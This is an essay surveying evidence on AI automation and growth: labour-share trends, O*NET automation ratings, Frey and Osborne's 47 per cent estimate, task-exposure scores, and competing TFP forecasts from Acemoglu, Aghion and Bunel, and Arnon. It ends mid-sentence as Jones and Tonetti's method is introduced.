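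The recent record lows in labour's share of income are weaker evidence about AI than they seem, because most of the decline came before generative AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that labour's share in US nonfarm business fell from 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, cited in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), says the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001.

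AI could also lower labour's share of income without automating any work. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centres is crowding out investment in housing and factories. Data centres employ very few people for the capital they use, so this shift reduces the demand for labour.

All of these can make automation look faster than it was, but offsetting changes can make it look slower. Suppose machines take over 3 per cent of an industry's human tasks in five years, and new tasks of equal value appear in the same industry. The industry's labour share does not change, so Acemoglu and Restrepo's method records no displacement and no reinstatement. It detects them only when one exceeds the other within an industry. The true rates of both were therefore probably higher than the table shows. A stable labour share is poor evidence that little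 automation is happening, and the near-perfect balance before 1987 is compatible with either a slow or a very fast turnover of tasks.

### New tasks in a rapid takeoff

Past automation never left Americans without work for long, and new tasks are a large part of the reason. New tasks can also limit growth. If σ is below one and only people can do the newest tasks, each new essential task is another weak link. Even if machines took over every task that exists today, output would still depend on how fast people did the tasks added since. On this view, a forecaster who counts how many existing tasks AI can do is measuring progress against a list that keeps growing.

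People who forecast rapid takeoff expect machines to do the new tasks too. Past data can't easily refute this, because the economists' models assume the opposite. The model that Autor and colleagues adapt from Acemoglu and Restrepo, for example, assumes that labour's advantage over machines is greatest in the newest tasks. This was reasonable because people did new work first. Engineers could build a machine for a task only after somebody had worked out how to do it, and programmers could computerise only work that they could reduce to rules.

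Restrepo finds modest gains from past automation but describes AI as a "general recipe" for automating work that was previously out of reach, since it can learn skills that people have but cannot put into words. If an AI system could learn a new task as quickly as a new employee, firms would have little reason to hire the employee. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* similarly argues that displaced workers moved into jobs that needed judgement and creativity, and that no earlier technology was aimed at those abilities.

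In the model used in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share settles at about 40 per cent if AI brings no new tasks for people, and at about 60 per cent if new tasks balance the automated ones. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) states that workers can hold their share only if new tasks absorb people faster than AI displaces them. It accepts that the two have roughly balanced in the past, but argues that with AI, displacement may outpace the absorption of people into new tasks.

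A sceptic can reply that much new work never depended on machines being unable to do it. Drama therapists and conference planners entered the census index because tastes and incomes changed. Autor and colleagues find that when the age structure of the population raised demand for an occupation's services by one standard deviation, the occupation gained about 16 per cent more new titles, many of them in personal services that few patents related to. Customers may still want a person for some of this work, however capable machines become. This is a decent argument that people will still have jobs, but a weaker one against fast growth, because such jobs would hold growth back only if people spent a large part of their income on them.

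The census index doesn't show what share of new tasks initially went to people. A job title enters the index only when enough workers report it as their main job, so the index misses any new task that went straight to a machine. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that automation patents plausibly create new tasks for machines and that their data cannot measure these tasks. Eighty years of new titles show that people kept finding new work, but the fraction of new tasks that went straight to machines could have been rising throughout that period.

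## Automation levels in 832 occupations, 1999 to 2019

Asking people how automated their jobs are gives more direct evidence about automation than job titles, patents or income shares. The US Department of Labor has collected such ratings for more than twenty years, and Robin Hanson and Keller Scholl used them to test claims that an automation revolution had begun. Those claims owed much to an estimate in *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk from computers, "perhaps" within a decade or two.

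### Where the 47 per cent came from

Frey and Osborne began with O*NET's descriptions of 702 occupations. They and a group of machine-learning researchers read 70 of them and judged whether the latest computer-controlled equipment could do each job, given enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought machines could do every task in it, and a 0 otherwise. Thirty-seven of the 70 got a 1.

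To score the rest, they chose nine O*NET ratings that they expected to measure obstacles to automation. Three concern dexterity and cramped workspaces, two concern creativity, and four concern social skills such as persuasion and caring for others. They trained a statistical classifier on the nine ratings of the occupations labelled 1 or 0, then used it to estimate the probability that each occupation was automatable. They counted occupations at 0.7 or above as high risk, and these employed 47 per cent of American workers.

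Frey and Osborne checked the classifier by training it on half of the 70 labels and having it predict the other half. It scored almost 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That shows the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right.

In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) doubt several of the labels. Accountants and auditors were labelled 1 (automatable), although O*NET's description of the job includes giving advice. The instruction to assume "enough data" also excluded the work of gathering information, which is a large part of some jobs. Of the thirteen non-routine office and professional occupations labelled automatable, twelve score average or above on the importance of getting information. Frey and Osborne also treated dexterity as an obstacle to automation, yet occupations that need more of it tended to get higher automation probabilities.

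The headline number also depends on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland recalculated it as 64 per cent with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31 per cent with 0.9. They also discuss an estimate by Arntz and colleagues, who allowed for people in the same occupation doing different tasks and put only 9 per cent of American jobs at risk. But Coelli and Borland attribute most of that gap to coarser data, which sorted all work into 39 occupation groups, so the low figure isn't much more reliable than the high one.

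Frey and Osborne were more careful than many of the people who quoted them. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they left out wages, regulation and public resistance. But they also said machines would probably replace the high-probability occupations "relatively soon".

The press mostly reported the alarming predictions. *Robots, Automation, and Employment* (Wolters 2020) quotes a 2017 Guardian headline, "Robots will destroy our jobs – and we're not ready for it". In an October 2019 debate between Democratic presidential candidates, a moderator cited a study saying that automation could take about a quarter of American jobs in ten years. Hanson opens *Automation*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, with that debate.

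### What O*NET asks

Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, looked for signs of a revolution in the amount of automation, its pace and the kinds of jobs it reached. Programs that learn from data should suit different work than conveyor belts do, so if such programs were taking over, the features that distinguish automated jobs from others should have started to change.

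The ratings come from an O*NET question, "How automated is your current job?", with answers from 1 ("not at all automated") to 5 ("completely automated"). Most of the people who answer are ordinary workers in the job, although Scholl and Hanson call the results expert reports. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel write in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* that the usual sample is 20 to 40 workers per occupation, and that specialists answer for small occupations that are hard to survey. In *Predicting Job Automation* (2024), Sampson reports that most kinds of job average a little over 2, while jobs that need the most preparation average 1.9.

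These ratings can't be converted into the automated share, β. A rating of 3 doesn't mean that machines do 60 per cent of the tasks, and the step from 2 to 3 may be larger or smaller than the step from 3 to 4. The data therefore can't provide an automation rate for a growth model or a numerical limit on growth. They can only help test whether a break has occurred.

O*NET also updates its ratings on a rolling basis. Each yearly release has new survey answers for roughly 100 occupations and carries over the old ones for about 800. Scholl and Hanson had 1,505 reports on 832 occupations over twenty years, an average of fewer than two per occupation. A typical job therefore has one earlier and one later rating, at dates that differ from job to job.

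### Old-fashioned predictors

Scholl and Hanson used regressions to find out what predicts a job's rating. They report the results as R², the fraction of the variation in ratings that a set of predictors accounts for.

Pay, employment and two published scores of each job's vulnerability to future automation together predicted automation levels with an R² of about 0.15. In theory, pay should matter because a machine saves more when it replaces expensive workers, and employment should matter because a design that suits many workers spreads its cost further. The best 25 of O*NET's 251 job features predicted automation levels better, with an R² of about 0.55, and adding pay, employment and the vulnerability scores to them improved the prediction little.

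The strongest single predictor of an occupation's automation level was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. The importance of repeating the same tasks was another predictor. Both are more characteristic of factory automation than of machine learning. The best predictors did not change between 1999 and 2019.

An R² of 0.55 overstates how well the features predict automation. Choosing the best 25 of 251 features improves the fit partly by chance, although random features would reach only about 0.1. A bigger problem is that workers answered the questions about pace and automation in the same questionnaire, and a worker who says that a machine sets the pace has nearly said that the job is automated. But this overlap doesn't explain why the predictors stayed the same for twenty years, which is the finding that counts against a revolution.

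The average rating did not change significantly either. Jobs did become more suitable for automation, and the changes in their features predicted a rise in the average rating of about a third of a standard deviation. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson attributes these changes to automation itself, since automating one task makes the tasks next to it easier to automate. It is unclear why the ratings do not show the predicted rise.

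### Workers may have changed what they call automation

Scholl and Hanson acknowledge that the people who rate jobs may have raised their standards, in which case automation "may have increased greatly" without appearing in the data. Sampson gives the example of a word processor, which an office worker might once have counted as automation but now regards as ordinary equipment.

Two other studies found falling ratings, which suggests that this has happened. Sampson compared the 2011 ratings of 397 occupations with ratings that O*NET had updated since 2016. The rating fell in 243 occupations and rose in 151, and the average rating fell by 0.12 points on the five-point scale. Freeman and colleagues found that 17.4 per cent of workers called their jobs highly or completely automated in 2005, compared with 14.3 per cent in 2015.

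Automated jobs might simply be disappearing. Travel websites don't fill in questionnaires, as Sampson points out, so an agency's most automated work drops out of the survey once no person does it. Freeman and colleagues can check part of this explanation by splitting the change into separate pieces:

change in the average = changes within occupations + changes in the mix of occupations + a small interaction

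Changes within occupations lowered the share of highly automated jobs by 2.9 percentage points, and shifts in the mix of occupations lowered it by 0.6, while the interaction between the two raised it by 0.3. Most of the fall therefore came from people in the same occupations reporting less automation, not from automated occupations shrinking. This calculation can't show whether automated jobs disappeared within each occupation.

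Rising standards for what counts as automated are a more likely explanation for the lower ratings than a real decline in the automation of American work. In the same surveys, the importance of computer knowledge rose by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, the largest rise among the kinds of knowledge that Freeman and colleagues highlight. They also cite a count showing that the average occupation used 12.5 categories of software in 2015 and 15.8 in 2018.

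If so, the flat average is almost no evidence that automation has been steady. The unchanged predictors are better evidence, because a general rise in standards would lower every job's rating without changing which jobs were rated most automated. Standards could have risen faster in offices than in factories, which would hide a shift of automation towards office work, but the two changes would have to match quite closely for the predictors to stay unchanged.

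Scholl and Hanson conclude that jobs became more suitable for automation, but Freeman and colleagues find that the share of workers whose pace depends on equipment fell from 18.6 to 16.5 per cent between 2005 and 2015. The two studies cover different years and occupations, and Freeman and colleagues weight each occupation by its employment, so both results could be right. Still, equipment-driven pace is the strongest predictor of automation, and it declined for at least part of the period.

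### No link to pay or employment

On average, pay and employment did not change in jobs whose automation rating rose. Scholl and Hanson tested six statistical terms, and one was significant. It suggested that employment grows with automation, but with six tests there is about a one in four chance of getting at least one significant result by luck, so this is weak evidence.

Freeman and colleagues similarly found that occupations' automation ratings in 2005 explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how their shares of employment changed over the next decade.

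Scholl and Hanson conclude that workers "have little to fear" even if a revolution comes. Their evidence doesn't support this, partly because the changes they observed were small and a revolution would by definition be large. The ratings are also too noisy to measure changes in a single occupation well. If individual answers typically differ by about a point from the occupation's average, the average of 30 answers will often be off by 0.2, and the difference between two such averages by more. These errors are larger than the average change Sampson found. They largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of occupations, but they could easily hide a real effect when a researcher compares the change in each occupation with its employment.

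Sampson found that the only good predictor of how an occupation's rating would change was its starting level. Jobs with low ratings in 2011 tended to rise relative to jobs with high ones. Sampson suggests that the easily automated jobs had little left to automate, or that AI was reaching skilled work. Sampling error would also produce this pattern. If the 30 welders surveyed in 2011 happened to work in unusually modern plants, the next 30 would probably report less automation even if welding had not changed.

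Studies of narrower groups do find effects. Restrepo describes industries in which employment fell as firms adopted robots, and Hanson accepts that automation may have effects in such categories. Aaronson and Phelan (2020), in *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, studied minimum wage increases, which give employers a reason to replace low-paid workers. They found that automation had accelerated in the decade after the financial crisis and was replacing a wider range of routine low-wage jobs. This contradicts the idea of a steady pace for at least one part of the workforce, though the change is far smaller than the revolution described in headlines.

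### How the 2013 forecast has done

Frey and Osborne's scores give a rough idea of which jobs are already automated. Sampson found that the scores account for about 10 per cent of the variation in the latest ratings, while the 2011 ratings alone account for 46 per cent. The scores did not predict which ratings would change, with an R² of 0.000. Much of the measured change is probably noise, so even an excellent forecast would have scored low on this test, but it should have scored above zero.

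Employment data are more precise. Coelli and Borland found that employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 per cent between 2013 and 2018, against about 10.9 per cent in the others. Using the full range of probabilities, they found that employment grew 6.6 percentage points less over the five years in an occupation with a probability of 1 than in one with a probability of 0, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. After they accounted for whether the work was routine, the gap shrank to 2.7 points and could have been due to chance. Economists had been distinguishing routine from non-routine work for a decade before Frey and Osborne, who thought the distinction was no longer adequate. The number of personal care aides, an occupation Frey and Osborne rated high-risk, nearly doubled to over two million.

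In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel, one of Freeman's co-authors, compared the growth of 27 occupations before and after the advances in AI of the early 2010s. Well-known writing on automation had used these occupations as examples of jobs under threat. The table shows some of them, with the Bureau's earlier projections.

| Occupation | Actual change, 1999–2009 | Projected change, 2008–2018 | Actual change, 2008–2018 |
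|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | −0.5% | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193.3% | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Fast food and counter workers | +35.1% | +13.7% | +29.7% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +40.3% | +26.3% | +13.7% |
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| All occupations | +10.5% | +10.1% | +6.6% |

Earlier computers had hardly affected ten of the 27 occupations, so a sudden decline in those jobs would have suggested that AI or robots were the cause. Employment in these ten grew by 13.9 per cent between 2008 and 2018, about twice as fast as employment overall. It grew by 2.7 per cent in the other seventeen, which older software had also affected. Handel concludes that job loss did not accelerate in general.

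Programmers and telemarketers lost jobs much faster than the Bureau had projected, and faster than in the previous decade. These declines show that official projections can miss a steep fall in a particular occupation, but they aren't evidence of a new kind of automation, because both began before modern AI. Such falls were also uncommon. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 per cent of occupations, with 9 per cent of jobs, shrank by a quarter or more per decade.

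The employment record refutes the popular version of Frey and Osborne's claim, in which nearly half of American jobs were about to disappear. Their actual claim was about what machines could do and gave no firm date, so none of this strictly refutes it.

Their ranking of jobs may prove more wrong than their total. They expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers with little education, and they thought creative and social skills would protect most professionals. The ratings of generative AI in Liu and colleagues' scenarios suggest the opposite, with the most educated workers losing ground.

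### Would a revolution have shown up early?

Scholl and Hanson's published data end in 2019, before generative AI was in wide use. In May 2025 Hanson added a note to Overcoming Bias reporting that, according to Scholl, five more years of data "doesn't change the results much". O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* lists 101 occupations with new survey answers in the 29.0 release, out of 881 updated to date. At that pace, most of the ratings available to Scholl would have been from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so a large jump in automation after that could have gone unseen.

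Hanson argues that even older data are informative because most revolutions "grow from precursor trends". If automation were going to take a quarter of American jobs in the ten years after 2019, the early stages should already have been visible in 2019. This is a sensible way to test a forecast before its deadline, and it poses some challenge to people who said in the 2010s that the revolution was already happening.

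The weakest premise is that the precursors have to appear in job ratings. By 2015, as Handel recounts, image recognition, speech recognition and machine translation had made remarkable advances that often surprised experts in the field. These advances were precursors in the ordinary sense of the word, but they appeared in research results while O*NET's ratings stayed flat. Farming had a similar gap, with self-propelled steam engines at work decades before tractors replaced most horses. We would expect flat job ratings if no revolution is coming, but also if the technology exists and few employers have adopted it. How much warning the ratings give depends on how long adoption takes, and people who expect a rapid takeoff think adoption will be quick.

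Scholl and Hanson write that if a revolution has begun, it has not yet noticeably affected this sort of data, but that later data may reveal it.

Hanson also has a theory of why displacement should stay slow no matter how fast machines improve. In an older post, quoted in Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs*, he suggests that jobs differ enormously in how capable a machine must be to replace a person, and that the required ability may be spread fairly evenly over many powers of ten.

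Suppose, as an illustration, that the machine performance needed to automate the remaining jobs is spread evenly over twenty powers of ten, and that machines become ten times better every five years. Machines would then take over 5 per cent of those jobs every five years. Engineers would see spectacular technical progress while economists saw slow automation, which roughly matches the historical record.

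The result depends on the jobs being evenly spread. If half of them instead lay between 10^8 and 10^10, with the other half spread evenly over the rest of the range, machines would automate less than 3 per cent of the jobs every five years for forty years. They would then automate half of all the jobs in the next ten years, while improving no faster than before.

The slow, steady pace of past automation is evidence that the jobs already automated were well spread out in the abilities they required. It is much weaker evidence about the remaining jobs. Many of those might need the same missing ability, such as understanding ordinary speech and writing, and a machine that gained it would become a candidate for all of them at once.

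## From exposure scores to a ten-year growth estimate

Within months of ChatGPT's release, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated the tasks of nearly every American occupation by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could speed them up. Economists have since used such ratings to forecast growth. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula and get about 0.7 points a year.

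### How to score a task

Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, took 19,265 tasks from O*NET and gave each one of three labels:

- **No exposure:** a language model would not halve the time the task takes at the same quality.
- **Direct exposure:** a worker with nothing more than a chat window could do the task in half the time or less.
- **Exposure through software:** the chat window is not enough, but software that somebody could build on top of the model would halve the time.

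Repairing faulty products gets the first label because it requires manual work, and translating a text gets the second. Prescribing allergy medicine gets the third because a model can suggest a diagnosis and draft the prescription, but a doctor still has to decide.

An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed, and it comes in three versions. The table gives the averages over all tasks.

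| Version | What it counts | Human raters | GPT-4 as rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Direct exposure only | 15% | 14% |
| Middle | Direct exposure, plus half of exposure through software | 31% | 35% |
| High | Both in full | 47% | 56% |

Under the middle version, 80 per cent of American workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent are in occupations with more than half exposed.

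The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had reviewed language models' answers for OpenAI. They knew the models well but not the jobs. They mostly rated general activities without seeing which occupation was involved. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" therefore got a single label, although a casino cashier does it across a counter and an online merchant does it on a computer. Eloundou and colleagues collected extra labels where disagreements were large.

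GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 81 per cent of the time on which tasks were directly exposed. They would have agreed about 75 per cent of the time by chance, because both left about 85 per cent of tasks out of this category. The published figures imply that GPT-4 picked only about a third of the tasks that people picked. The correlation between their ratings was 0.22 for direct exposure and 0.65 for the high version, so they agreed more about what software might one day do than about what a chatbot could do at the time.

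These exposure scores do not measure how much the software is used. The raters did not consider what it would cost, whether the law would allow it, or whether anyone would want it. For example, they labelled negotiating contracts as exposed through software, even though they noted that many people would first have to accept new tools.

### Do rival scores agree?

Exposure scores from before ChatGPT hardly agree with one another. In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023) compared a dozen of them, along with related measures such as the share of workers with degrees. On average, one measure accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in another. The best single measure accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in workers' risk of claiming unemployment benefit between 2010 and 2020, while Frey and Osborne's score accounted for 0.1 per cent. All the measures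 together accounted for 29 per cent, and Frank and colleagues take this as a sign that each captures a different part of AI's effect.

Newer scores agree more closely with each other. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had three language models rate the O*NET tasks on four properties that should make automation easier or harder, such as how much training data exists and how much of the skill people can't put into words. Eloundou and colleagues asked quite a different question, but the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.72.

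Schaal regards this as validation of the method, but the support is weaker than it looks. Both studies gave language models the same short task descriptions, and the models may have responded to the same superficial cues. One of Schaal's three models gave high scores to almost every job with "technician" in its title, including pharmacy and forest technicians.

Records of actual use are a better check. *Artificial Intelligence & Labor* (2026) compares seven exposure scores with the use of Anthropic's Claude models in 586 occupations and finds a moderate match. About 45 per cent of use came from the most exposed tenth of occupations. The scores therefore distinguish office work from roofing, but they leave much of the variation in who uses AI unexplained. For this reason, Anthropic (2026) now combines Eloundou and colleagues' ratings with its own usage data, giving more weight to tasks people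 already bring to Claude.

### Acemoglu's calculation

To get from tasks to growth, Acemoglu relies on Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten:

gain in TFP = the task's share of total costs × the percentage saving on the task

Suppose threshing makes up a fifth of a farm's costs, and a better machine cuts the cost of threshing by 10 per cent. The farm can now grow the same wheat for 2 per cent less, so its TFP rises by 2 per cent. For small savings, an economist doesn't need to know σ, because the cost share already reflects how heavily the farm relies on threshing. For large savings, σ matters. If σ is below one, threshing's share of costs falls as threshing gets cheaper, so each further saving adds less to TFP.

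Applied to AI, the calculation has four inputs:

1. **Tasks exposed to AI make up 19.9 per cent of the economy.** This comes from a second rating by Eloundou and colleagues, which sorts tasks by how much of the work a model could complete.
2. **Firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for 23 per cent of these within ten years.** The figure comes from a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, software that interprets images. At the prices of the time, American firms would have saved money by adopting it in only 23 per cent of the tasks it could do.
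3. **AI saves 27 per cent of labour costs on those tasks.** This is the average from two experiments. Customer service staff with an AI assistant became 14 per cent more productive, and professionals doing writing tasks with ChatGPT became 40 per cent more productive.
4. **Labour accounts for 57 per cent of the cost of exposed tasks.** The saving applies to wages, not to buildings or equipment.

The result is:

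0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

The estimated gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is 0.7 per cent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The Marginal Revolution post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes the abstract of an early draft, which puts the ten-year gain at "no more than" 0.71 per cent. A revision lowered the yearly figure to about 0.06 percentage points.

The estimate is small mainly because the first two inputs together imply that AI will affect only 4.6 per cent of the economy in a decade. Even if AI eliminated all labour costs in that 4.6 per cent, TFP would rise by only 2.6 per cent, or about a quarter of a point a year. For this formula to produce a much larger number, AI would have to affect more of the economy.

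### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel make that argument. They take an exposed share of 60 per cent from a study of the abilities each job requires, rather than its tasks. They point out that fixing the share worth automating at 23 per cent assumes the cost of AI won't fall for a decade. Svanberg and colleagues project that this share will reach about 50 per cent after ten years if computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year, as they did in the years before 2022, and about 80 per cent if costs halve every year. For the saving, Aghion and Bunel add an experiment in which programmers became 56 per cent more productive, which Acemoglu excluded because its task was too narrow. They also use the customer service workers' later gain of about 25 per cent instead of the first month's 14. These changes raise the average saving to 40 per cent.

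The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, published a third version in September 2025. Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, keeps the 23 per cent as a starting point but doubles Acemoglu's exposed share. Arnon also adds a timetable for generative AI, starting with ChatGPT in 2022, by combining the adoption curves of personal computers, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones. Each of these reached between 40 and 50 per cent of workers about ten years after its first mass-market product, and then spread more slowly.

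| Input or result | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio of second to first | Arnon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of economy exposed | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 | 40% |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 23%, rising |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 25%, rising to 40% |
| Adoption where it pays | Complete in ten years | Complete in ten years | – | Gradual, over decades |
| TFP gain after about ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 | 1.5% |
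| Added to yearly TFP growth | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 9.7 | 0.2 points at peak, in 2032 |

Acemoglu uses the same labour share as Aghion and Bunel, so the first three rows explain the whole gap between their estimates. Aghion and Bunel choose a moderately more optimistic value for each of these three inputs. The differences multiply to almost a factor of ten, and the exposed share contributes the most.

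Arnon attributes the difference between Penn Wharton's and Acemoglu's exposed shares to how they interpret one score. Eloundou and colleagues' second rating sorts tasks into five bands by how much of a task a model could complete: none, up to 50 per cent, 50 to 90 per cent, 90 to 99 per cent, or all of it. For convenience, they also gave the bands scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took the score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do half the task, which fell short of his threshold of more than half, so he left out the whole 50-to-90 band. Arnon includes that band, counting each task in it as 70 per cent exposed, and also gives the next band more weight. These changes raise the exposed share from 20 to 40 per cent.

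If Arnon is right, two of Acemoglu's inputs are also mismatched. He counts only tasks that AI could do at least 90 per cent of, but the 27 per cent labour saving he applies to them comes from experiments in which AI only helped people. AI that can do 90 per cent of a task should save more labour than that, unless checking its work takes up most of the time it saves.

Aghion and Bunel's inputs have the opposite problem. Their 60 per cent covers a very broad range of work, but their 40 per cent saving comes from programming, writing and customer service, which suit language models unusually well. The average saving across that 60 per cent would probably be lower. They also assume that a share of tasks equals a share of GDP, which is roughly true only if exposed work is spread evenly across industries. Using the lowest and highest inputs they consider credible, they get a range of 0.07 to 1.24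 points a year, with Acemoglu's estimate at the bottom.

Arnon's long-run results depend on an assumption about which industries will grow. Arnon projects that AI will raise TFP by 3.7 per cent by 2075, and that a boost of nearly 0.04 points a year will continue after everyone has adopted it. The boost continues because exposed industries, which already have faster productivity growth in Arnon's data, come to make up more of the economy. But Eloundou and colleagues found no relationship between an industry's exposure and its productivity growth since 2012. Farming and manufacturing also give reason to doubt the assumption, since both shrank as a share of employment while their productivity rose quickly.

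### Estimates from other data

Aghion and Bunel also make a forecast without exposure scores, by assuming that AI will raise productivity growth about as much as earlier technologies did. Labour productivity growth in the United States rose from 1.4 per cent a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2 per cent in 1996–2007, when computers and the internet spread, and then fell to 1 per cent. In Europe, growth was 1.3 points higher in the 1920s, when electricity spread, than before the First World War. A similar wave from AI would therefore add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year until it ended. This estimate is generous because it attributes the whole rise in growth to one technology. Still, the historical record, read this way, supports a larger effect than Acemoglu's formula does.

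The economist Jonathan Haskel gets a similar estimate from past investment in software and research. A talk notice from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, gives his central estimate as up to 1 percentage point a year of extra labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

Modelling industries in more detail also tends to raise the estimate. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project gains separately for 65 American industries and find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Related work on the G7, summarised in SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, estimates a gain of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in labour productivity growth for highly exposed countries such as the United States, depending on whether adoption is slow,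 medium or fast. Official forecasters are closer to Acemoglu. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* reports that the Congressional Budget Office added 0.1 points a year for AI in its February 2026 outlook.

Even the highest of these figures would leave growth far below 20 per cent a year. If AI added 1.3 points to the usual 2 per cent, income per person would double in about 21 years instead of 35, which would be a major change in living standards but not a rapid takeoff.

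### What the formula leaves out

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains that Acemoglu's framework distinguishes four ways AI could raise productivity. His estimate includes machines taking over more tasks and machines helping people with the tasks they keep. It leaves out the other two, which are machines getting better at tasks that are already automated and the creation of new tasks and products. It also leaves out faster scientific research.

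He leaves these out for three reasons. He doubts that AI will produce large-scale scientific advances within the ten years he is forecasting. He also argues that some new products, such as better tools for manipulating people online, will be harmful, so higher spending on them would not make anyone better off. Finally, he prefers measured effects to guesses.

These are good reasons for a cautious ten-year forecast, but they don't make it an upper limit. Leaving out improvements to already automated tasks is particularly hard to defend if Jones and Tonetti are right that most of the gain from automating a task comes afterward, as the machine keeps improving. Aghion and Bunel also leave out AI's effect on research, so they call their estimate a lower bound. They expect a permanent rise in the growth rate, in addition to the temporary one, if AI helps scientists find ideas faster. They are cautious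 about the size of the permanent rise because chemists still have to make and test the new materials that a program proposes by the millions. They also note that the few large companies that control the data and computing power AI requires could reduce growth by keeping out new competitors.

Acemoglu thinks early experiments, if anything, overstate the savings from AI. They covered easy-to-learn tasks, which have a clear measure of success. Many of the remaining tasks, such as deciding how to treat an unusual patient, depend on context and have no such measure, so AI should learn them more slowly and save less.

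AI's progress since then partly supports him. Some of the largest advances have been in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But they also show that "easy to learn" can include work that very few people can do. The distinction helps predict which tasks AI will master first, but it is a poor guide to their value.

### The inputs in 2026

The exposed share is the most outdated part of the estimate. The raters in 2023 had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing about the past year. They put tasks that required longer documents, recent facts or a search through a company's files in the "exposure through software" category. Models in 2026 can handle all of these, so the high version of the score, about half of all tasks, now better describes what AI can speed up than the low version, 15 per cent. Arnon's figure of 40 per cent of the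 economy therefore looks more plausible than Acemoglu's 20 per cent. Most physical work is still rated as unexposed. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and roofers' helpers, had no exposed tasks.

The 23 per cent figure for tasks worth automating was always a stand-in. A firm that wants a vision system for one job often has to pay to build it. A language model's developer spreads the cost over millions of users, so a firm can try the model on a new task for almost nothing. That should make far more tasks worth automating, although firms still have to pay to reorganise the work around AI.

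Adoption has also been faster than Arnon's historical pattern. About 26 per cent of American workers used generative AI at work in late 2024, according to a survey Arnon cites, and two of the surveys collected by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab in 2026 show the figure rising towards half. The earlier technologies took about a decade to reach that level. However, such surveys count a worker who asks a chatbot for help once a week as a user, so they can't show how many tasks have changed.

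Usage data produce much higher growth estimates. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's figure of 0.06 points a year with a range of 0.7 to 1.8 points, which Anthropic derived with the same accounting framework from people's use of Claude. Anthropic's data reflect what people now do with AI, which experiments from 2023 could not. But people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, and the savings on those tasks are probably larger than on others.

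The newer evidence suggests that Acemoglu's estimate is too low, and that AI that mainly speeds up office work would more reasonably be expected to add several tenths of a percentage point a year to growth. We can't yet tell from productivity statistics which estimate is right. Arnon estimates that AI added only 0.01 points to growth in 2025 and will add 0.09 in 2027. The statistics showed no visible break in trend by mid-2026, as all but the most optimistic of these forecasts would predict.

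People who expect a rapid takeoff think AI will become able to do nearly every task, including physical ones, at a tiny fraction of the cost of labour. The formula can't represent that case properly, whatever its inputs. All four inputs are fractions, so their product can't exceed one, and the largest possible gain is a doubling of TFP in ten years, or about 7 per cent a year. Yet if AI did all work for nothing, costs would fall to zero and output per unit of cost would have no limit. The formula misses this because it treats a percentage saving as an equal percentage gain in output. That is accurate when the saving is 0.7 per cent of all costs, but a saving of 90 per cent would allow ten times as much output from the same resources, not 90 per cent more.

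## Jones and Tonetti's measure of the share of tasks automated since 1950

Exposure scores forecast what AI could do, while Jones and Tonetti estimate which tasks machines have already taken over. By their count, machines did 33 per cent of the essential tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. They use this series to estimate how much of past growth came from automation.

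### How a language model counted the tasks

No statistical agency records which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but it would have been hard to make different people apply the same standards to hundreds of tasks across seven decades. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research instead, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. The procedure has three steps:

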